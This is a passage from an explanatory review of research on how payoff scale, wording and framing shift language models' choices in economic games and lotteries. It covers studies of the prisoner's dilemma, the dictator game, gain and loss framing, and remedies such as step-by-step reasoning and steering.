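Your best responses also stay the same if you are unsure what the other player will do. If you think they will choose A with probability q, A's advantage is 4q + 2(1 − q) in the original utilities and half that in the new ones. An equilibrium is a combination of best responses, so the equilibria stay the same too, even if the other player's utilities don't change.

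Best responses also stay the same when a different amount is added to your payoffs for each action of the other player. You receive that amount whatever you do, so it doesn't affect which of your actions is better. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, call games related in this way strategically equivalent. They find that such games can turn out very differently for players who follow the maximin rule, which picks the action with the best worst case. The small example below shows only your payoffs, where higher is better.

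| Your action | Other player chooses left | Other player chooses right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Top, with 5 added on the right | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Bottom, with 5 added on the right | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Your best responses are top against left and bottom against right, before and after the change, but a maximin player switches from bottom to top. Multiplying the whole table by one positive number is safer because it also preserves the maximin choice.

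The main caveat is that when a table's entries are money or other physical amounts, larger stakes can sensibly change a choice. The earlier example with logarithmic utility showed this for lotteries. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, attitudes to risk make no difference, because defecting gives you the lower penalty whatever your partner does, but other concerns can still matter. Suppose you expect your partner to cooperate, and you dislike betraying them as much as you would dislike 3 extra units of penalty. Defecting saves you 2, so you cooperate. If every penalty is ten times larger, defecting saves you 20, so you defect, even though your preferences are the same. A concern of fixed size can reverse your choice only once as the stakes rise, because the saving from defecting keeps growing.

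### The same dilemma at ten scales

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied the penalties in the first table by each of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000, so the largest penalty ranged from 0.1 to 10,000. They presented the game as a criminal interrogation and told each player to minimise its total penalty over ten rounds. They also told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". Each of five commercial models played against a copy of itself in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. In total, the models played 10,000 games and made 200,000 decisions.

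The table shows how often the models cooperated at seven of the ten scales, averaged over languages and characters. The last column gives the gap in percentage points between the highest and lowest rates across all ten scales.

| Model | ×0.01 | ×0.1 | ×0.25 | ×1 | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 37.9% | 37.1% | 45.2% | 43.5% | 40.7% | 40.1% | 8.1 |
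| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 54.0% | 64.4% | 57.6% | 63.3% | 66.3% | 65.3% | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 69.4% | 87.2% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 73.4% | 68.2% | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.9% | 41.1% | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 44.0% | 81.5% | 80.9% | 87.7% | 65.4% | 86.5% | 63.6 |

Some gap would appear even if scale had no effect, because ten samples always have a highest and a lowest value. To account for this, Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times. For four of the models, no shuffled gap was as large as the real one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, only a few were at least that large.

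Grok's cooperation rate fell from 81.5% to 63.0% when the penalties rose from 0.25 to 0.5 times their original size. It then recovered, peaked at 91.0% when the penalties were twice the original, and dipped again when they were 100 times the original. A fixed dislike of betrayal would reverse a choice only once as the penalties grew, and random variation in a model's answers doesn't easily explain the pattern either. Under the formula that Buchanan and Foster used, the log-odds between two actions are proportional to the difference in utility, so larger penalties should make a model choose more decisively in one direction. Either explanation would work only if cooperation moved in opposite directions at different scales for different languages or characters.

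Repeating the game may have made the swings larger. All five models' choices depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's, so a different opening move can persist through all ten rounds. In about 60% of games, a Grok player made the same choice in every round.

Averaging across models hides much of this, because some models became more cooperative at scales where others became less so. Individual models' cooperation rates varied by an average of 25 points over the ten scales, but the combined rate varied by only 15.

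#### Penalties of one or less

At the two smallest scales, where no penalty in the prompt is larger than 1, telling players that they were cooperative or selfish had a surprising effect. The table shows the cooperation rate of players told they were cooperative minus the rate of players told they were selfish, in percentage points.

| Model | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
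| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

With small penalties, all five models cooperated less when the prompt called them cooperative. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when called cooperative, as expected, while Qwen and Grok still cooperated less. A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, cooperated more in both penalty ranges. Han and colleagues report its results only in their supplement because it was a preview release and others may be unable to repeat the test.

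The story may explain Qwen's and Grok's behaviour. A suspect can cooperate with an accomplice by staying silent or with the police by talking, and Han and colleagues think these two models took "cooperate" to mean cooperating with the police. But the word is equally ambiguous at every scale, so this doesn't explain why Claude and Gemini changed direction.

Claude's overall cooperation rate barely moved with scale because two large changes cancelled out. Cooperation rose from about 28% at the two smallest scales to 52% at the others among players that read the cooperative line, but fell from about 50% to 32% among those that read the selfish line.

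#### What the scaling results leave open

The effect of scale also varied with the language of the prompt. Within each model, the gap was about twice as large in the most sensitive language as in the least. This may be due to a mistake in the Arabic and Chinese prompts rather than to language itself. Those prompts describe the numbers as penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward. A model that treated the numbers as rewards would always choose B, since 10 is more than 6 and 2 is more than 0, and the researchers would count this as cooperation.

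Han and colleagues cannot tell whether the models reacted to the size of the penalties or to how the numbers were written. A penalty of 0.02 is smaller than a penalty of 2, but "0.02" is also less common in text. A researcher could separate the two explanations by changing the unit along with the number, for example from 2 dollars to 200 cents. This keeps the stakes the same, so even someone whose choices depend on the stakes has no reason to choose differently.

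The models used about two tokens per decision on average, so they chose without writing out any reasoning. The results may not apply to models that calculate before choosing.

### Predicting choices from one description to another

Researchers usually test a model on a few descriptions of a game and assume that its behaviour will carry over to others. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested that assumption on seven economic tasks. They used 40 descriptions of each task, mostly written by ChatGPT. The procedure had four steps:

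1. Draw random payoffs, put them into each description, and record what the model chooses.
2. Take several descriptions and fit a linear rule that predicts the choice from the payoff numbers alone.
3. Use this rule to predict the model's choices under a description that played no part in the fitting.
4. Compare it with a second rule, fitted to other choices made under that same description.

Suppose a model gives away half its money under most descriptions, but only 30% when the money is described as a bonus from work. For a bonus of 1,000, the rule transferred from the other descriptions predicts a gift of 500, while the rule based on the bonus story predicts 300. If the story made no difference, the two rules would agree except for sampling error.

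#### Two measures of the loss

By one measure, the transferred rule's typical error was on average about 3% larger than the other rule's when models answered directly and about 1% larger when they reasoned step by step.

The main measure, total variation distance, gives a much more dramatic result. Dong and colleagues sort each choice into a cell according to what the model did and which of up to 20 bands contains the rule's prediction. Doing this with both rules gives two sets of shares, P and Q. The distance is

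½ × the sum of |P − Q| over all cells,

which runs from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no overlap. If changing the rule moves 30% of choices out of one cell and into another, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. This is also the most by which the average of any score between 0 and 1 could change, provided that the score depends only on the cell. Across four conversational models and all seven tasks, the average distance was 0.349.

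| Task | Possible answers | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Give money to a stranger (dictator game) | Hundreds or more | 0.525 |
| Send money that grows and may come back (trust game) | Thousands | 0.525 |
| Offer a split that the other player can refuse (ultimatum game) | Tens of thousands | 0.480 |
| Contribute to a common fund (public goods game) | Hundreds or more | 0.464 |
| Guess a fraction or multiple of the average guess (beauty contest) | 11 to 51 | about 0.20 |
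| Choose an action from a two-by-two payoff table | 2 | about 0.20 |
| Choose between two lotteries | 2 | 0.052 |

Dong and colleagues point out that distances are largest in tasks that invite thoughts of fairness, trust or cooperation. The number of possible answers could also explain this. Many choices share the same cells when there are only two answers, so movements in opposite directions cancel out. When nearly every choice is a different amount, each has its own cells, and a small shift in the prediction can move it to a new cell with nothing to offset the move. The measure therefore tends to give larger distances in the four tasks that involve sharing money.

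Sampling error also adds to the distance. Without a baseline, such as the distance between two rules fitted to separate samples from the same description, it is unclear how much of the 0.349 comes from the wording. When Dong and colleagues replaced the linear rule with a random forest, which is more flexible, the average rose to 0.611. Noise may explain part of that increase, because flexible rules vary more from sample to sample.

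The 3% figure, by contrast, can understate the effect of changing the description. If a model's choices already vary widely within one description, a shift between descriptions adds little to the total error. Predictions could differ by a quarter of the typical error (√(1.03² − 1) ≈ 0.25) and still raise the error by only 3%. A third calculation, which is easier to interpret, found that for direct answers the description explained 7.6% of the variation in choices, in addition to what the payoffs explained.

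#### What step-by-step reasoning changed

Prompting the models to reason step by step lowered that share from 7.6% to 3.4% and the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326. The distance fell most in the two-by-two payoff tables, by 80%, but rose by 21% in the ultimatum game. Fairness came up in 89% of the written reasoning about that game, and what counts as fair may depend on the story.

Dong and colleagues also tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, whose distances were 0.049 on lotteries, 0.129 in the guessing game and 0.049 on two-by-two tables. Each was close to that of the best conversational model in the same task. None of these tasks involves sharing money, so it is unclear from these results whether a reasoning model would also be steadier where fairness matters.

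### One vote described in two ways

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models from 11 families two descriptions of the same life-or-death vote between A and B. The individual version states that choosing A guarantees survival and that choosing B means death if less than half of the voters choose B. The collective version states that those who chose B will die if most people choose A, but everyone will survive if most people choose B.

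Each model answered each version 20 times in separate conversations. The models chose B in 4.3% of responses to the individual version and 68.8% of responses to the collective version. Excluding refusals and other unusable replies, the figures are 4.5% and 76.5%. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it. The three DeepSeek models chose B 25% of the time in the individual version and 35% in the collective version, a difference that could be due to chance.

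Wang and Zhang present the versions as logically equivalent, and they include a table showing that each voter has the same fate in both. But the prompts don't state everything in that table:

- Only the individual version says that people who choose A are certain to survive.
- The individual version describes only what happens to the reader and leaves the fate of other voters to inference.
- The collective version doesn't say what happens if the vote is tied.

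The versions are equivalent only if the reader fills these gaps with certain reasonable assumptions. Someone who cares only about their own survival should choose A in both, because B is never safer. Someone who wants to save others may choose B after reading the collective version, because it makes clear that enough votes for B will save everyone, while the individual version never mentions anyone else's death.

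The wording may also change what a voter expects other people to do. Nobody dies if everyone chooses the same option, and people die only if a minority chooses B. A voter who expects others to read the collective version and choose B can safely do the same. The models' own votes would support that expectation, since B would win easily under the collective wording and lose heavily under the individual one.

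The effect was smaller in responses that included visible reasoning. Under the collective wording, models chose B in 25% of responses with visible reasoning and 81% of those without. Under the individual wording, the figures were 0.3% and 5.4%. The two groups of responses may come from different models, so the reasoning may not have caused the difference. Wang and Zhang suggest that wording matters more when models cannot communicate, but they could not test this because every model in their experiment voted alone.

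### Allies, enemies and currency traders

In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) changed the whole setting of the prisoner's dilemma. Their payoff table used rewards. Each player received 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 5 and the other player received nothing. A language model turned this table into stories on ten topics, set in the real world or an imaginary one, about allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances. It wrote 100 stories for each combination of topic, world and relationship. Three models, either the same as the one that wrote the stories or different from it, then chose whether to cooperate or defect as one of the characters.

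GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72% of cases, with neutral characters in 61%, and with enemies in 44%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 54%, 49% and 40%. The topic had an even larger effect on Llama's choices. It cooperated in 26% of stories about sport and 75% of those about twenty-first-century global politics. Each model received every story twice, with the labels of the two actions swapped. The swap alone changed 15% of decisions for Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each, and 21% for GPT-4o.

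Many of the stories give no numbers, because Robinson and Burden wanted to stop models from recognising the game. Some of these stories also no longer describe a dilemma. In one, the Roman and Sassanid empires can each build up their army or their economy. Both enjoy moderate growth if they make the same choice, whichever it is, so mutual cooperation has no stated advantage over mutual defection. In another, two prime ministers decide whether to endorse an American presidential candidate. A leader who does so alone will suffer, but there is no stated gain for the other leader.

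Even a story that preserved the amounts perfectly could justify different choices for allies and enemies. Suppose a player values each unit that the other player receives at w units of their own:

- If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5. Cooperating is better if w is above 2/3.
- If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w. Cooperating is better if w is above 1/4.

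A player whose w is 0.8 for allies and 0 for enemies should always cooperate with allies and always defect against enemies, even though the amounts and the player's principles are the same in both cases.

#### Hiding a gift inside a trade

In the dictator game, the other player has no influence over the outcome. *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), used a version in which Player A offers Player B a share of a pot. If Player B refuses, Player A keeps everything, so a selfish Player A should offer nothing. Most of the ten open-weight models tested offered close to half.

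Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as currency trading. A trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. With a 40% discount, the trader receives $60,000 and the buyer gains $40,000, as if they had split $100,000. Offers moved towards zero in this version, and those of both Llama 4 models fell to zero.

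The disguise also affects what the game can reveal about a model's preferences. To estimate each model's dislike of unequal splits, Cook and colleagues assumed that offering a share p of up to one half has a value of

(1 − p) − α(1 − 2p),

where α measures the dislike of keeping more than the other player. Keeping everything is worth 1 − α and an even split is worth 0.5, so the even split is better if α is above 0.5. In the original game, the estimates were above 1.4 for eight of the nine models that they could fit, compared with about 0.4 in the human research they cite. By the same formula, offering nothing to the currency buyer implies an α of 0.5 or less. A model that does both has no single α that covers both settings.

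Its choices may still be reasonable. In the dictator prompt, two players must divide a pot, which suggests that neither owns it yet. The trader already owns the currency and has no obvious reason to give an institution a discount. Cook and colleagues chose disguises that put more social distance between the parties, because people in experiments are less generous to those who seem distant. They also found their disguises by trial and error, so a typical retelling may have a smaller effect.

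The model's role also mattered. Llama 4 Scout offered about 45% of the pot when it played Player A, but recommended offering about 1% when it advised Player A. An adviser may reasonably be less generous with a client's money than a player is with its own. The question in the trading prompt is what the trader should do, which resembles a request for advice, so a fair comparison needs a dictator prompt written from the same point of view.

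The size of the pot made almost no difference to the offers, whereas Han and colleagues found large effects of scale. The two results don't necessarily conflict. The models in the dictator game chose a percentage, which can stay the same however large the pot is. Cook and colleagues also checked only whether offers rose or fell steadily with the size of the pot, so they could have missed a sudden change at very small amounts.

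### Are the same payoffs in a new social setting still the same choice?

Dong and colleagues argue that a model should choose the same way however a decision is described, provided that the user cares only about the payoffs. They divide every description into features that affect the user's payoff and features that don't. If the user has exactly one best way of choosing for each set of payoffs, a model that serves the user perfectly must choose that way under every description of those payoffs. For example, a lender may want decisions to depend on an applicant's income and debts, whatever the tone of the application. If the tone changes the model's decision, the model is not doing what the lender wants.

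The argument is valid, but it assumes that someone has correctly separated the features that matter from those that don't. The other player's identity and the ownership of the money may both matter. In Dong and colleagues' standard version of the ultimatum game, the other player is an anonymous participant, while in the retellings it is a collaborator who helped with the work. Many people would say that a collaborator deserves more. Even a selfish player might offer more, because a collaborator could be quicker to reject a low offer.

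Game theory allows for this by distinguishing utilities from money. If the numbers in a table are utilities, they already include any concern for the other player, so a story that turns a stranger into a friend changes the numbers and therefore the game. If the numbers are money, the table stays the same, but it doesn't alone determine what a reasonable player should do.

Taken too far, this reply would excuse any inconsistency, since a defender could always say that some detail of the setting mattered. It is convincing only when the defender can name the detail and explain why it should push the choice in the observed direction. A defender can easily explain why a model would be more generous towards allies, but not why its choice would change when "Player A" becomes "Employee 47", which Dong and colleagues give as an example of an irrelevant label.

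When a model acts for a user, the user can specify the goal in advance, for example by telling the model to maximise the user's own payout in dollars and ignore who receives the rest. The correct offer is then zero in both the dictator game and the currency trade, and a model that offers half the pot in either one has failed to follow the instruction.

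## Why does wording move choices, and what reduces the effect?

Two broad studies of economic choice in language models seem to conflict. Bini and colleagues found that newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, which they scored as less rational. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models chose almost as if they were calculating expected value, largely regardless of how the researchers presented the options. The reasons for this difference offer clues about why wording affects a model's choices.

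### Two experiments with different models and questions

Bini and colleagues tested twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. They took a large model, a smaller version of it and a predecessor from each of four companies. They asked the models 16 classic questions from psychology, six about preferences and ten about beliefs, such as how far to trust a small sample. They coded each answer as rational, human-like (the mistake most people make) or "other".

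Across all four companies, newer and larger models gave significantly fewer rational answers to the preference questions. Among the Claude models, Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On the belief questions, newer and larger models gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro mostly gave the rational answer to two of the ten questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

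Only two of the six preference questions compare descriptions of the same choice: the 1,000/2,000 example and the shopping problem about a jacket and a calculator. The others measure traits such as impatience or a dislike of unknown odds. Among the large models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered the 1,000/2,000 example as most people do, taking the sure gain and gambling on the loss in all 100 responses. Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both questions every time.

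Ge and colleagues tested seven widely used commercial models, seven open-weight models and six intermediate training stages of the open Olmo 3 family. They used three pairs of lotteries, each with a gain and a loss version, and presented them either with stated odds or as a record of past payoffs. They also varied the order of the options and asked the models to answer with a letter alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. Each model answered 324 questions ten times each. For comparison, 360 people in the United States chose between the same lotteries.

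Among the commercial models, the correlation between the choices of any two reasoning models, or any two conversational models, was above 0.8. Between a reasoning model and a conversational one, it was typically 0.6 or lower. Neither kind chose much like people did. The most human-like commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with the human answers.

### Is it the model's age, its size or the questions?

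The models' age does not explain the disagreement. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 all came out in 2025, after every model that Bini and colleagues tested, and they were still sensitive to order and to requests for an explanation. Bini and colleagues tested no reasoning models, so even their newest models were conversational ones.

The two studies partly agree on the effect of model size. Ge and colleagues found that larger models resembled both people and an expected-value maximiser more closely than smaller models did. They measured these resemblances as two correlations, which can rise together, whereas Bini and colleagues assigned each answer to only one category, so a human-like answer could not also count as rational.

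The questions also differ in whether expected value can settle them, which may matter more. In each of Ge and colleagues' pairs, one lottery has a higher expected value, so a model that chooses by expected value can calculate an answer. In the 1,000/2,000 example, the expected values are equal, so the calculation leaves the choice open. Ge and colleagues' lotteries are in this respect more like the belief questions than the preference questions. Belief questions also tend to have answers that a model can work out, and those are the questions on which larger models did better.

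Neither study gave reasoning models two strictly equivalent descriptions with equal expected values. There is little other evidence, partly because Chandramouli and Gernand left reasoning models out of their experiment on gain and loss wording. They cited Ge and colleagues' finding that such models are largely insensitive to that wording. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about a third of their recommendations when the wording changed, but those prompts came from a user whose phrasing might carry information.

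A better test would give the conversational and reasoning versions of one open model a problem like the 1,000/2,000 example, but with unfamiliar amounts. A second problem would make the sure option slightly worse. For instance, one description could offer a sure gain of 450 and the other a sure loss of 550, which both leave 1,450. If the reasoning version is consistent only in the second problem, its consistency comes from calculating expected values rather than recognising that the descriptions match.

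### What the frame score rewards

Ge and colleagues measure frame consistency as 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|. All three of their loss versions are reflections, so a model scores higher if it reverses its choice between the gain and loss versions. The table applies the score to simple ways of choosing between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a sure 3,500.

| Chooser | Picks the gamble, gains | Picks the gamble, losses | Score |
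|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected value | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Always takes the sure amount | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always takes the first option (gamble listed first) | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always takes the first option (gamble listed second) | 0% | 0% | 0 |

A model that always picks the first option is unaffected by the word "lose", but it still scores zero if the calculation treats the two orders separately, as Ge and colleagues' definition of a context implies. Conversational models had strong position bias, so some of their apparent sensitivity to gains and losses may be sensitivity to order.

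The coin-tossing row may explain why people scored surprisingly well. A formula fitted to the human data suggests that participants split almost evenly when choosing between losses, although the estimate is imprecise. If p(loss) is 0.5, the score cannot fall below 0.5, and a 60–40 split over gains yields 0.9. An evenly divided group can therefore score well even if many of its members change their choices with the wording.

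### Stated odds and a record of outcomes

When Ge and colleagues replaced stated odds with a record of 20 or 100 past payoffs, all the commercial models chose more like people and less like an expected-value maximiser. They call this change the description-history gap. It was modest for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, somewhat larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and much larger for the conversational models. People, by contrast, moved closer to expected value when they saw a record.

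A finite record of draws can differ from the odds that produced it, and can even omit a possible outcome. One of the lotteries offers a 10% chance of 7. There is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that all 20 draws pay nothing, and a reader of that record would not learn that a payoff of 7 is possible.

Even with perfect arithmetic, a model can choose the worse lottery if it sees only a sample of outcomes. Another pair of lotteries offers a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96, with expected values of 33 and 32.64. If a separate record of 20 draws represents each lottery, the difference between their average payoffs has a standard error of about 14.6, some forty times the true difference of 0.36. Picking the lottery with the higher average is then little better than choosing at random.

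Some of the difference between choices made from stated odds and choices made from a list of past outcomes is therefore a sensible response to different information. This fits the finding that many models chose more rationally after reading 100 outcomes than after reading 20. But conversational and reasoning models read the same kind of records, so sampling error does not explain why the conversational models changed so much more. The conversational models may be worse at extracting frequencies from a long list, or more likely to stop using expected value when the odds aren't stated.

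### Paired models point to reasoning

Commercial models differ in many ways that their makers do not disclose. Ge and colleagues could make a closer comparison with open models that come in a conversational and a reasoning version. They fitted a formula that gives each lottery a value V based on its amounts and probabilities, and then predicts

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[V(A) − V(B)])).

The parameter β measures how decisively the model chooses. When β is near zero, the model chooses almost at random. At 1,000, the highest value the fit allowed, it nearly always picks the lottery that the formula values more highly. The fit has one β for gains and another for losses, but it doesn't account for option order or requests for an explanation, so the formula's predictions get worse if those details affect choices. In the table, the typical error is the square root of the mean squared error that the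 researchers report for stated odds.

| Model | Version | β, gains | β, losses | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Conversational | 57 | 0.01 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reasoning | 1,000 | 403 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B | Conversational | 56 | 0.01 | 20 |
| Qwen3-30B | Reasoning | 726 | 1,000 | 6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Conversational | 215 | 121 | 20 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Reasoning | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 |

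In every pair, the amounts and probabilities predicted the reasoning version's choices far better than the other version's. The two versions are the same or nearly the same in size and model family, so this is the best evidence that training for mathematical reasoning matters. The advantage was less reliable when the models read records of outcomes. Qwen3-30B's reasoning version remained decisive, with values of 668 and 585, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B's values fell to 7 and 0.82.

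Earlier training in mathematical reasoning was not enough to keep the conversational Olmo model's error low. That model started from an early reasoning version whose typical error was already about 3 points, but the error rose to about 17 points after the first stage of conversational training. The later training may have overwritten what the model had learned, or consistent choices may depend on working through the problem before each answer, which the conversational version is not trained to do.

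Asking for a one-sentence explanation made most of the conversational models choose more like an expected-value maximiser, but asking for a mathematical explanation often produced a smaller improvement. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with either request than with neither. The prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a model could state its choice first, in which case the explanation could not influence it.

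### Do models copy what people choose?

Language models learn from text in which people make and discuss choices, so they may repeat the choices that usually accompany a particular wording. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy human choices. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that the two were worth the same per unit.

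In one condition, the model read that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which shows a taste for Tenits. It then chose between a sure amount in one currency and an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. The two currencies were worth the same, so the gamble carried no risk. When the sure amount was also 10, 37.5% of the simulated participants took it only if it came in the currency that people liked. When the sure amount was 5, half of what the gamble paid, 17.0% still took it only in that currency.

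In a second experiment, the models were told that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This was not evidence of a taste for Tenits, since anyone would prefer the larger amount if the two currencies had equal value. The models copied the choices to a similar extent as in the first experiment, and GPT-4o inferred a human preference for the chosen currency in every session.

The strength of the evidence also made no difference to the models' responses. When Yechiam and Tarabeih described an experiment in which participants disliked losses, both models became less willing to risk a loss, whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583. In another test, GPT-4o was given the abstract of a paper reporting that people weigh losses almost twice as heavily as gains. It then weighed losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains, compared with 1.09 times when it was given nothing to read. The model may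 have been following instructions more than imitating the people described, because the prompt told it to answer using only the information provided.

These experiments show that models copy choices reported in a prompt, but not that human choices in the training data cause framing effects. To show that, a researcher would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with and one without texts that describe such choices. The prompts also added a fact about other people, so they were not equivalent descriptions of the same choice.

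Two other results fit the imitation hypothesis. Bose found that naming the framing experiment greatly widened a model's framing gap. When Bini and colleagues gave their models a summary of prospect theory and told them to avoid the mistakes it described, the models made more of those mistakes.

Imitation of people cannot fully explain these effects. Conversational models reacted strongly to the order of the lotteries, while people hardly did. Even with gain and loss wording, a model could reproduce the typical human answer to a famous problem and still choose quite differently from people on a new one.

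### Training on human approval

Bini and colleagues instead conjecture that training on human feedback could make a model's preferences more human-like. This common form of training raises the probability of answers that raters prefer, and raters may prefer answers that match their own intuitions. The researchers suggest that advanced models rely more heavily on this training, which would explain why those models gave fewer rational answers.

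Their data cannot test this, because all twelve models had some training on human feedback and the companies do not disclose how much. Newer models also differ from older ones in training data, size and design.

The Olmo models provide a little evidence against the conjecture. Ge and colleagues found no systematic change in the models' choices after direct preference optimisation, a training stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For the conversational 7B model, the estimate of β went from 309 to 320 for gains and from 130 to 142 for losses. However, preferred answers do not have to come from human raters, and the lotteries may not have prompted the intuitions that raters reward. A stronger test would be to train one model on human ratings and another on correctness alone, then compare them on strictly equivalent pairs.

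### What happens inside the model

Some researchers look for the effect of wording in a model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes as text passes through its layers. *Framing Matters* studied three small open models this way, using moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas. It varied the values a story emphasised, the time horizon of the consequences, or how vivid the description was.

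Emphasising different values changed 36% to 47% of decisions, compared with 18% to 22% for plain paraphrases. Vivid wording changed no more decisions than paraphrasing did. The researchers converted the internal states at each layer into scores for the two answers, as if that layer were the last. Cases with a changed decision diverged from the rest mainly in the middle-to-late layers.

This shows where the effect appears but does not explain it. A model's final scores must differ when its answer differs, so some late divergence is inevitable. The frames also do more than reword the choice. In one example, "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading", which states a consequence that the original leaves out.

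In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether biases such as anchoring, stereotyping and favouring the first option correspond to particular directions in a model's internal states. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other discouraging it. A simple classifier used the models' internal states to identify which prompt they had read, with an average accuracy of 97.8%.

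An earlier attempt exceeded 99% accuracy, but the classifier had only detected whether the prompt contained an extra instruction. The revised prompts shared the same structure but still differed in words such as "reliable" and "do not reliably". The classifier could therefore be accurate because the states encode the recommendation in the prompt, even if they don't cause the model's bias.

Changing a model's internal states is a better test of cause. Subtracting the learned direction during processing, a technique called steering, reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. But learned directions did only 1.6% better than random ones, and a direction learned from one kind of bias worked about as well on the others. Disturbing the internal states changes these answers, but there is little sign that a specific mechanism produces each bias.

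### How much do the remedies help?

The studies measured different outcomes on different tasks, so the table shows the direction and rough size of each effect but not a strict ranking.

| Remedy | Source | Outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of a rational investor | Bini and colleagues | Rational answers about preferences | Up 4.3 points |
| Same role plus a summary of prospect theory | Bini and colleagues | Rational answers to three questions about risk | Down about 29 points |
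| Reasoning version of the model | Ge and colleagues | Typical error of a formula that ignores order | From 17–20 to 3–6 points |
| Instruction to work out both probabilities | *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* | Advice that differs between frames | From 34.2% to 22.8% |
| Restating both versions in a standard form | *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* | Advice that differs between frames | From 34.2% to 6.7% |
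| Instruction to be objective | *Framing Matters* | Decisions that differ between frames | From 22–32% to 51–53% |
| Steering plus a prompt about values | *Framing Matters* | Decisions that differ between frames | From 22–32% to 13–21% |
| Steering away from a bias direction | Huang and colleagues | Biased answers | Down 26–32% |

#### Instructions and roles

The rational-investor role, a one-sentence instruction telling the model to think of itself as an investor who uses expected utility, increased rational answers by only 4.3 points. The role of an ordinary retail investor reduced them by 3.9 points. The choice of model can matter far more than the role, since Gemini models were 22.9 points less likely than GPT models to answer the preference questions rationally.

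Some of this change may be unrelated to consistency. If a model gambles in both versions of the 1,000/2,000 example, and a role makes it take the sure option in both, its score rises even though it is no more consistent than before.

Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help, which seems odd given how well reasoning models do. The answer format may explain this. In the standard prompt, the model had to give its choice first and then explain it in fewer than 50 words. If that format was kept, any written calculation came after the choice and could not have affected it.

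Huang and colleagues also found that the effect of instructions depends on the problem. Telling a model to ignore the order of the options made its answers much less dependent on position, raising its score by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Similar warnings about errors of judgement lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. A model can easily follow an instruction to disregard position, but a warning that intuition is unreliable does not help it make a better estimate.

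#### Longer reasoning

The evidence that reasoning reduces the effect is strongest where a calculation can settle the choice, as in Ge and colleagues' lotteries. In the dilemmas of *Framing Matters*, 32.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's decisions changed with the frame, and this rose to 58.3% when the model was asked to reason step by step. Instructing the models to be objective had a similar effect on all three. Two answers chosen by coin toss would differ half the time, so rates this close to 50% may mean that the instructions made the answers more erratic rather than making the models pay more attention to the frame.

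The evidence on games also fits this difference between the two kinds of task. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of how a game was described most in simple payoff tables, and increased it in a game about fairness. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on decisions accompanied by emotional stories and found no significant shift in their choices. Its estimates are imprecise, with intervals of about 10 points on either side, and an emotional story is a different kind of frame from a change between gains and losses.

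#### Changing internal states

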